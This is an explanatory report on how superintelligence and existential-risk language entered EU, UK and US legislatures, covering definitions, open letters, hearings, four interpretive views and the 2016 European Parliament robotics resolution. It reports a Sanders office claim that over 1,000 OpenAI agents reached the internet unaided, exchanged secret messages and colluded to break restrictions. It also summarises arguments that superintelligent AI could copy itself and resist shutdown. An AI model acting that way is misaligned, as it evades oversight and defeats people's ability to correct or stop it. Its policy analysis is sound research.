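# Superintelligence and Existential Risk in EU, UK and US Lawmaking: How the Language Arrived and What It Changed

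## What counts as superintelligence language, and where legislatures record it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No developer has announced one as of December 2026, but legislators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States already debate the prospect. Some fear that people could lose control of such a system or that it could end the human species, and a few have introduced bills to ban it. Others think the subject distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring. People disagree about how much this debate changed the laws that passed, and that disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the terms mean and which kinds of documents they appear in.

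"Superintelligence language" here means talk of superintelligence, artificial general intelligence, human extinction or loss of control over AI in a legislature's records.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive work, while superintelligence means one that is more capable. No definition of AGI is widely accepted, however. In 2024 four US senators, calling themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, acknowledged that "there is not widespread agreement on the definition of AGI" and asked the Senate's committees to write a better definition. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the passage.

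In speech the boundary slips. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from the film *The Matrix* and told colleagues that its rogue machine army was a form of AGI. He described AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention, according to the transcript that US Congress (2025) published. "Meets or exceeds" takes in both terms at once. Representative Jill Tokuda, at the same hearing, preferred "artificial superintelligence, ASI" and called it one of the largest existential threats of the day, as the news site Transformer reported in *Washington is waking up to AGI*. British ministers are warier. The government's reply to a House of Lords question on 26 January 2026, in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), was that people still dispute both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve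 it. (Hansard is the official transcript of the UK Parliament.)

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and loss of control could in principle happen with a much weaker system. Lawmakers tend to conflate the two. Hansard records that when a peer asked what economic risks superintelligent AI posed, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered by citing the UK's AI Security Institute's work on capabilities that would "test the limits of human control".

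Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery, unlike a loss of control, which might be local and brief. The term also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and existential risk from AI does not depend on superintelligence. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that increasingly capable systems could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. A legislator can therefore take extinction seriously while doubting that superintelligence is possible, or believe in superintelligence and worry only about which country builds it first, and the US Congress has members of both kinds.

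Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or very large damage, short of extinction. It is the usual term in US state law, partly because a court could apply it after the harm occurred, which would be impossible after extinction. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes damage above $1 billion.

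The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot). Unlike catastrophic risk, systemic risk has no casualty threshold. A model that did widespread damage to fundamental rights or public health across Europe could meet the definition without killing anyone, so the term can cover concerns about civil rights as well as human extinction.

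### Where the words came from

Researchers had used most of this vocabulary for decades before legislators took it up. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

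The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word superintelligence in a 1998 paper and made it widely known with a 2014 book of that title. He mainly worried that a system with any badly chosen goals would have reasons to resist correction. The argument stayed mostly among specialists. As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They partly blamed science fiction films for making the subject embarrassing for academics.

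Three short public texts did much to change that.

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. The institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not comply. The signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs, but the words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear in the body of the letter. The footnotes cite both Bostrom's book and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper by critics concerned chiefly with bias and other present harms. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the institute's list of *Open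 Letters* now gives 31,810. Members of the European Parliament then negotiating the AI Act responded with their own letter.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US nonprofit, condensed the message into a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because the statement proposes no policy, it was easy to sign and easy to quote in a hearing or a law journal. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites it in arguing that international law already obliges states to regulate AI.

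The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg's report on the 22 October launch, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which is a less precise test and arguably a higher one. The signatories ranged from the Duke of Sussex to Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which presented the statement as a successor to the center's own, counted more than 50,000 signatories in the early weeks. The total has since reached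 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

In its press release, the institute began its case with economic displacement and the loss of civil liberties, and ended with extinction. Legislators could therefore cite the statement for several different reasons.

### Kinds of record, by legal weight

The same phrase can matter a great deal in one kind of legislative document and almost not at all in another. The table lists the kinds of document from least to most significant.

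| Record | What it is | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A member's words in a debate | None by itself, though UK courts may consult a minister's words to read an ambiguous statute |
| Question | A member's question and the government's reply | The government is expected to answer; the answer creates no duty for anyone else |
| Witness testimony | Evidence that an outside expert or company gives to a committee | None; it informs members |
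| Committee report | Findings and advice from a group of members | Advisory, though US courts sometimes use a report on a bill to interpret the resulting law |
| Non-binding resolution | A position that a chamber adopts by vote | Political pressure only |
| Backbench bill | A draft law from a member without government or leadership backing | None unless it passes |
| Recital | An introductory paragraph of an EU law, which explains its purpose | Guides courts in reading the articles, but creates no duty by itself |
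| Operative article | A numbered provision of a law in force | Binding, usually with penalties |

The middle of this order is open to argument, because a backbench bill could become binding law but may have only one sponsor, while a resolution has a majority behind it but will never bind anyone. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, that such bills very rarely become UK law because Parliament gives them so little time. Some documents don't fit into a single row. The four US senators put their request for a definition of AGI into a roadmap of ideas that, in the words of the Senate AI Working Group, "merit bipartisan consideration", but no committee was required to act on it.

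Examples from the top and bottom of the table show what the ranking is for. On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated a question from the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard). The debate created no new legal obligations for companies or government departments. The AI Act does not mention superintelligence, but since 2 August 2025 it has required providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists this change among the year's main events. A search for the word "superintelligence" would score the Lords debate high and the AI Act at zero.

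### Counting words, and what the counts miss

The simplest way to trace how this language entered lawmaking is to find the date it first appears in each kind of record. A phrase that appears in testimony one year and in a backbench bill three years later, but never in an enacted article, has been discussed without becoming law. The method is slow but needs little statistics, and it depends on guessing the right search terms. A search for "superintelligence" would miss "ultraintelligent machine", "human-level AI" and a minister's remark about the limits of human control.

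Frequency is the other common measure, and Stanford HAI has the longest series. Its *2021 AI Index Report* found that mentions of AI in congressional documents (legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports) more than tripled between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 Congresses. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 136 mentions in the committee reports of the 2023–24 Congress, up 83.8% from the previous Congress. It also counted 710 mentions in the UK Parliament between 2016 and 2024, second only to Spain's 1,200. Across 75 countries and territories, total mentions rose from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024.

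The newest edition, from 2026, has no mention counts in its policy chapter. Stanford HAI instead counted witnesses at congressional hearings on AI: 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between the Congress of 2017–18 and the current one, industry's share of witnesses grew from 13% to 37%, while academics' share fell from 26% to 15%. Witness counts may be more useful than mention counts for tracing how legislators adopted outside terms, since witnesses are one of the main ways those terms reach members.

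These figures all concern AI in general. The mention counts come from searching for the phrase "artificial intelligence" (or its translation), so a debate on hospital scans and a debate on extinction are counted the same way. In the international series, Stanford HAI also counts each sitting once, however often members repeat the phrase, and its list of databases leaves out the European Parliament. Nobody appears to have published a count of "superintelligence" for any of the three legislatures. The rise in AI mentions is at best an upper limit on attention to superintelligence, and probably a very loose one.

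Counting uses of the word itself could also mislead, because some are boilerplate. When an MP asked how the government was monitoring artificial superintelligence, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied on 3 December 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and ASI (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Two weeks later, Baroness Lloyd's written answer to a peer opened with the same sentence. A program would count this as two ministers discussing superintelligence, although one department had reused a paragraph.

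Keyword searches also return many irrelevant speeches. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the UK's and the US Congress, from January 2023 to April 2026. The share matching their AI keywords rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. Their subject was AI and work, however, and when a language model read the 19,411 matches, it judged only 5,317 relevant. The model agreed with a human coder about relevance on 97.8% of the 538 speeches that both coded. The same method, a keyword search followed by screening with a language model, would suit a study of superintelligence language well, but it would need to cover upper houses too. Chueri and Törnberg concentrated on lower houses, which excludes the House of Lords and its moratorium debate of January 2026.

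*What Washington says about AGI*, an analyst's post on the web forum LessWrong, used one language model to gather the public statements on AI of every member of Congress and another to score how seriously each member took AGI. Roughly 20 scored as taking it seriously, and for 151 members the first model found no substantial quotes about AI at all. The analyst rightly calls the scores noisy, because the two dozen or so quotations came from whatever a web search turned up, and some belong to members whose only stated concern is that China might reach AGI first. The figure of 20 is therefore only a rough indication of scale.

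Reading whole hearings is slower than counting words, but it gets at what members meant. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) sorts by theme the exchanges in the "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and worked to shape how those present understood AI's past, present and future, which a count of the word "superintelligence" would have missed.

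## Four views of what the language did

Leach found that technology companies were shaping how senators understood AI. People who have followed these debates disagree about whom talk of superintelligence served. Campaigners for a ban think the warning was true and legislators heard it late. Several European researchers and digital rights advocates think the warning has helped AI companies by drawing attention away from harm their products already do. Some technology policy analysts consider it speculation that leads to badly drafted rules. Others, based on how the EU negotiated its AI Act, think the language changed laws only after negotiators had reworded it in more sober terms such as "systemic risk". Most people who argue for one of these views have a stake in the outcome as campaigners, drafters or advisers.

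### A warning that lawmakers heard late

ControlAI has organized its work around this view. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, its head, Andrea Miotti (2026), describes an "awareness gap". Preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic leverage and years of attention, and Miotti reasons that no government will commit these to a danger its officials have never heard of. ControlAI's staff therefore meet legislators one at a time, describe the risk of extinction in plain words and ask for a public statement. Miotti argues that if enough countries come to fear superintelligence as they fear nuclear war, they can ban it at home and enforce the ban abroad with inspections and sanctions. By March 2026 the staff had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, and about half of the UK members they briefed had later supported the campaign.

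Before that, members may have kept quiet more from embarrassment than from disagreement. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a ControlAI adviser recalls showing a draft statement to several MPs and staffers, who all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former UK defence secretary, made the security case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. Browne used to think nuclear war was the most dangerous threat to humanity and now puts superintelligence on the same scale. He argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first bomb test might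 ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that the chance was extremely small. AI scientists today report that they know of no way to control a system more intelligent than people. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence domestically and then recruit other states, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control.

Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 25 February 2026 that Congress was "way, way behind" in understanding AI, according to the Congressional Record (2026). He conceded that losing control to machines might sound like science fiction, but cited experts such as Geoffrey Hinton who say it could happen. By September, he and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and his office could cite events as well as experts. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* said that more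 than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to stop or pause if their systems outran their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to back up those promises. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

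Browne's comparison with the atom bomb is weaker than it looks, because nobody has a calculation for superintelligence like the one the physicists had. The danger is therefore unknown, not necessarily large. Browne could fairly answer that an unknown chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, because nobody gets a second attempt. It is also not obvious that no state has an interest in building superintelligence, since a government that expects to keep control of it has a strong one. The members of Congress who worry mainly that China will build it first seem to reason this way.

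It is also debatable whether lawmakers heard the warning late. In January 2024 the Brussels think tank CEPS published *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress today*, a complaint that such fears were already gaining influence with decision makers. It cited the reference to human extinction in Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's State of the Union address of September 2023, and the alarm around the UK's AI Safety Summit that year. On that evidence, some heads of government heard the warning well before ControlAI began briefing backbenchers. Miotti would presumably reply that mentioning a risk in a speech does not show that the speaker is convinced of it.

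ControlAI's supporter count has the same problem, because a member could sign its *Campaign Statement* without expecting extinction or wanting a ban. The statement attributes the extinction warning to scientists and chief executives, adds that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported more than 125 UK supporters in July. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author rated the recruitment among the fastest in recent British politics, though both belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. Even they wrote that it remained to be seen whether the support would become policy.

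### A distraction that suits the industry

Nicolas Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where US cigarette executives decided to ask for more evidence on the harms of smoking rather than directly fight the existing evidence. Other industries copied them. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives achieve the same result with a new method, by volunteering that their products might one day wipe out civilization. This warning makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor by comparison, and makes the people who built the products look like the only ones able to manage them.

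The evidence is the order of events. Kayser-Bril writes that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new models, and none of them observed it. That September, von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

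In AlgorithmWatch's earlier and more careful position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making AGI the sole focus. They explain why the subject might suit companies even if nobody planned it that way. If AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it does not, profits no longer matter, so a company can worry about extinction in public at no near-term cost. They also criticize the calculations behind longtermism, the school of thought that gives the far future priority over the present. When even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by a virtually infinite number of future generations, the result outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive now. They add that this method favors risks with short, easily modeled causes. Rights abuses could also lead to catastrophe, by eroding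 democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against any threat, but that chain is harder to quantify.

CEPS criticised longtermism using cost-benefit analysis. Policymakers normally discount the future, counting a euro of benefit next year as worth a little less than a euro today, partly because the benefit may never arrive. CEPS argued that longtermists in effect set the discount rate at zero and so must put the worst imaginable outcome ahead of everything else. It said this leads them to overlook climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to prevent.

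This argument does not work against the campaigners for a ban. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 100 years away keeps about 5% of its weight, but a harm three years away keeps about 92%, and Fortune reported that AGI could be as little as three years off. Browne and Sanders base their case on the danger to people who are now alive, so it holds at any ordinary discount rate unless the chance of disaster is very small. CEPS ultimately disagrees with them about how large that chance is. Loi and colleagues' point about costless worry applies to research grants and safety pledges, but not to the bill that Sanders and Casar announced, which would pause advanced AI development and threaten companies with dissolution.

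The holders of this view also disagree about what happened in Europe. Kayser-Bril says the diversion worked, while CEPS, writing soon after negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the Act, was relieved that EU regulators had not been swayed. The finished Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked, which would be surprising if the diversion had succeeded. Kayser-Bril only guesses at the motive, suggesting that chief executives "perhaps" met in secret but that simple opportunism is "more likely".

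The lobbying record gives mixed support to the view that companies profited from the alarm. In November 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* drew on internal documents to describe a push by large technology companies to limit rules on foundation models, the large models on which others build applications. That fits the charge that companies wanted voluntary rules. But the Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter, called exempting foundation models "a dangerous misstep" in *Protect the EU AI Act*. So the group that did most to spread the alarm and the companies that supposedly profited from it wanted opposite things from the same clause. Miotti goes further, saying in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that AI companies lobby hard to slow public awareness of extinction risk.

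*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reply to the distraction argument, breaking it into premises and testing each. According to the argument, talk of existential risk inflates hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies frame AI as a problem of the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. Swoboda and colleagues found ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the investment. They attributed executives' prominence to money and existing power, and noted that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy typically played risks down. They also argued that attention is not a fixed quantity, but conceded that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might spend its effort on cleaning training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction.

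Risto Uuk, the second-named author, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer. He and his co-authors noted that California's governor had signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, and took this as a sign that politicians were not neglecting present harms. California has since enacted a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, which weakens that evidence.

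### Speculation that makes bad rules

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, put this view to senators at a forum on "doomsday scenarios" in December 2023. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* objected first to vocabulary such as "God-like AI", a phrase the investor Ian Hogarth had popularized in a newspaper article that April. Omaar argued that such phrases accuse scientists of playing God, which polarizes people and implies that hubris must lead to disaster.

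Physicists had faced similar fears. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, opened in 2008, the press worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Some experts added to the fear: one 2001 paper proposed that, if space has more than three dimensions, future colliders would be "black hole factories". The collider ran without destroying the Earth. Omaar concluded that halting the research over a hypothetical disaster would have been a mistake.

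Browne's story about the atmosphere is almost the same but has the opposite moral. Neither story settles much, because the safe outcome of one experiment is little evidence about a different one. A way to estimate the danger in advance would help, but Omaar admits that policymakers have none, because some experts warn about AGI, others dismiss the warnings, and legislators cannot know which group is right. They must therefore "contend with the potential risks of AGI".

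Omaar distrusted the popular proposal for a scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, because research on AI safety is so young that a panel might produce only a brittle consensus. The alternative in the statement was an institute modeled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would agree on a definition of AGI, build tests to detect it and decide in advance whom to notify. The idea is modest and sensible, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the danger begins when AGI is detected. If AGI could quickly improve itself, the institute might have little time to use its plan.

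Omaar did not identify a rule that doomsday talk had made worse, but Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the AI Act inside the Commission, did. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports an interview he gave to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in September 2025. By his account, ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council, which represents the member states, was due to finalize its position. "Apocalyptic scenarios" followed, then the pause letter and von der Leyen's speech. The terms of the Commission and the Parliament were due to end in spring 2024, and everyone wanted to pass a law fast. So lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished text, though they could have started a separate, slower process. Mazzini now wants to stop the law or change it substantially.

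The blog Silicon Continent argues that the Act is holding Europe back, but it also points out that alarm about extinction cannot explain most of what it criticizes. The strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as educational software predate ChatGPT, and so does the tangle of national and European authorities. At most, talk of extinction made one part of the law worse. Mazzini blames the deadline as well as the alarm, and a rushed negotiation might have produced the same text without any talk of extinction.

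Sanders and Casar's proposed ban gives critics a better example. The summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under this definition, a prosecutor could argue that models already on sale in 2026 are illegal. Anyone who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Supporters can reply that this is a draft and that it is Congress's job to fix definitions. But critics predict that fear of catastrophe leads to drafting like this.

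### Language that worked only in translation

Nobody has set this view out as a theory, but the actions of the people who wrote the AI Act suggest it. In April 2023, about three weeks after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the law replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei et al., 2023), which SiliconANGLE (2023) covered on 17 April. They shared some of the letter's concerns and accepted its core message that AI needed serious political attention, but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They did not adopt the proposed moratorium. Instead, they promised rules for foundation models inside the AI Act and asked the US and Commission presidents to convene a summit.

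The Future of Life Institute had asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. The members reworded this as a request that laboratories make sure they "maintain control over the evolution of the artificial intelligence they are building", a duty that a company could at least try to perform.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, describes how the law itself changed. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses, such as screening job applicants, and made no provision for a single model that could serve thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in August 2021. The Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI that November, and the French presidency developed the idea in 2022. By late 2022 the member states had agreed to place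 some obligations on providers. In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a tiered regime for foundation models. The final deal in December 2023 set basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

Uuk never mentions extinction in this account, and gives large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as examples of systemic risk. Yet in an interview on the podcast The Creative Process, Uuk spoke of wanting to avoid "existential risk, extinction risks, mass surveillance". The Future of Life Institute adjusted its language in the same way when lobbying. In *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper for the last stage of negotiations, Brakel and Uuk (2023) cited warnings from AI pioneers, then asked for a strong law to steer AI away from "ongoing and growing harms". Campaigners as well as negotiators seem to have recast these concerns in words that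 worked in Brussels.

Uuk's chronology both supports and weakens this view. Several parties had spotted the gap before ChatGPT existed, the member states had agreed on obligations before the pause letter, and Uuk credits ChatGPT with making the problem "politically impossible to ignore". Perhaps the extinction language added nothing, and the negotiators did not need the warning they turned into law. Mazzini, who dislikes the result, is the best witness that it did add something, because blaming the alarm implies that it had an effect. The April 2023 letter is the firmest evidence of a link, because its signatories wrote that they had taken note of the pause letter and then made a promise that the Parliament kept two months later.

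PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, says the meaning of the warning did not survive translation into law. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* quotes its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling an audience that included members of the Parliament that the Act "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. On this view, the warning had lost its force by the time it became "systemic risk" in the Act.

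*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into law, as a flexible and unclear category, instead of resolving it. If so, "systemic risk" is vaguer than "extinction", the more alarming but widely understood term it replaced, because the Commission and the courts decide what it means.

That gives the officials who apply the term a good deal of power. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, a movement concerned with humanity's long-term wellbeing. Bertuzzi wrote that the movement's catastrophe-focused agenda was gaining influence, in competition with a tradition based on human rights. Extinction language could therefore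 affect how a law works after it has passed, even if the law's wording stays the same. Neither Uuk's history of the text nor a search of its articles would reveal such an effect.

### Where the views part

The four views disagree about who brought the language into lawmaking, whether it displaced concern for rights, and whether it changed enacted law. Legislative records can help settle these questions. The table lists what those records should show if each view is right. Some entries are inferences, since Omaar, for example, says little about rights.

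| If the language was... | Who carried it in | What happened to rights | What happened to enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning heard late | Scientists and small campaign groups; companies go quiet or lobby against it | Members who raise extinction also raise jobs and children; protections for rights do not shrink | Little so far; bans stay in bills and no law in force stops anyone building superintelligence |
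| A distraction that suits industry | Company executives, often while praising voluntary rules | As extinction talk rises, rights rules weaken, slip or lose time and staff | Weaker duties on present harms, with voluntary codes in their place |
| Speculation | Open letters, viral articles and images from films; mentions jump after headlines more than after technical findings | Practical discussion of every kind suffers, including discussion of rights | Hasty provisions with vague thresholds, added soon after a scare |
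| A prompt that negotiators translated | Campaigners start it; negotiators and officials reword it | Rights and large-scale risks share the same clauses, and the dispute moves to enforcement | Binding articles on systemic or catastrophic risk, with drafts and letters that lead back to the warnings |

What each speaker asked legislators to do, and when, is better evidence of who brought the language into lawmaking than the speakers' names alone. Independent scientists and company heads both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so either side can claim it. Browne writes that chief executives acknowledged the extinction risk many times but now "prefer to cloud the issue" to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril, writing in the same year, describes them as still promoting the idea. Browne is closer to the truth if company witnesses stopped using the language once legislators began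 to attach binding duties to it, and Kayser-Bril is closer if they kept using it and kept asking for voluntary rules.

A legislature might weaken its rules on discrimination for reasons unrelated to a debate on extinction in the same year, so the timing alone proves little about whether the debate distracted it from protecting rights. Silicon Continent notes that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, urged the EU to suspend the next phase of the AI Act, on high-risk systems, until it better understood the drawbacks. Draghi was concerned about innovation, which could explain a delay just as well as distraction could. Better evidence would be a case in which legislators dropped or postponed a protection and gave catastrophic risk as the reason, or moved staff and money from protecting rights to addressing catastrophic risk. Sanders's February speech is a small piece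 of evidence against the distraction claim. He spent more of it on jobs than on extinction, also raised children's emotional wellbeing and the environment, and proposed a moratorium on new data centers as the remedy.

Enacted law is the hardest of the three for telling the views apart, because two pairs of views fit the same surface facts. Campaigners who think the warning came late and people who think negotiators translated it would both expect the binding articles not to mention extinction. They disagree about whether the warning influenced the sober wording of those articles, which only drafts, letters and negotiators' recollections can show. Critics of speculation agree with the translation view that alarm helped to produce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but disagree about whether the rules are any good. The drafting record can show when a clause was added, but that doesn't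 settle whether it is a good one.

ChatGPT came out so soon before the pause letter that most of what legislators did in 2023 could have been a response to either. The European Parliament began debating robots and AI years before both, so its earlier records can show what members said about machines outthinking people without either to prompt them.

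## The European Parliament, 2016 to 2026

More than six years before ChatGPT was released, a committee of the European Parliament considered a draft resolution on robots that mentioned a threat to the survival of the human species. That mention had been removed by the time the full Parliament voted in February 2017. The drafts and most of the amendments are public, so readers can see who wanted it removed.

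### One recital in the 2016 draft

The Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but the treaties let it ask the European Commission to propose one. In January 2015 its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group to prepare such a request on robots and AI. The rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's text and steers it to a vote, was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), she mainly wanted a law on who pays when a robot causes damage.

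The draft opens with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose play introduced the word "robot". Recitals on robot sales, lost jobs, hacking, privacy and human dignity follow. In recital I, Delvaux then writes that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people do not prepare, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability "to ensure the survival of the species". The recital describes superintelligence, loss of control and existential risk without using any of those terms, so a keyword search would miss it.

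None of the draft's 38 numbered paragraphs depended on that sentence. Delvaux asked for a register of advanced robots, an EU agency for robotics and AI, compulsory insurance for robots and serious consideration of a general basic income. The proposed liability law would cover developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, so machines that might outthink people in "a few decades" fell mostly outside it. Delvaux did ask the Commission to update the law once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016. The draft's explanatory statement emphasizes human safety, privacy, integrity, dignity and autonomy, and does not discuss superhuman AI.

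The annex dealt with control in more practical terms. Delvaux proposed a voluntary code for robotics engineers, under which people should be able to undo a robot's last action or sequence of actions. She also proposed a model "licence" under which designers should build in "kill switches". An engineer could follow both without taking a position on whether machines would one day become more intelligent than people.

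The draft gives no source for the warning beyond a note of thanks to experts "from very diverse backgrounds". The idea was already in the news. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the Greek member Notis Marias wanted to cite Hawking's objections in a new recital.

### Who cut the warning

Committee members proposed five changes to recital I in October 2016. The table summarizes them, based on the European Parliament's published list of amendments.

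| Member | When AI might surpass people | The danger to control and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg (liberals) | Deleted | Deleted |
| Axel Voss (German Christian Democrat) | "Within the space of a few decades" | Deleted |
| Angel Dzhambazki (Bulgarian conservative) | "Within the space of a few decades" | Kept, but only "at some future point", and if people do not monitor AI closely |
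| Notis Marias | "Within the space of a few decades", and only "to some degree" | Kept |
| Mady Delvaux | "In a long-term perspective" | Kept |

Only the liberals and Voss wanted to remove the reference to the danger. Voss's amendment kept the prediction of superhuman AI within decades but left out any conclusion from it. The English version was evidently cut in a hurry, since it ends with AI surpassing human intellectual capacity "in a manner".

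Delvaux also softened the recital, but only its date. This was a smaller concession than it may seem, because someone can think extinction is possible without claiming to know in which decade it might happen.

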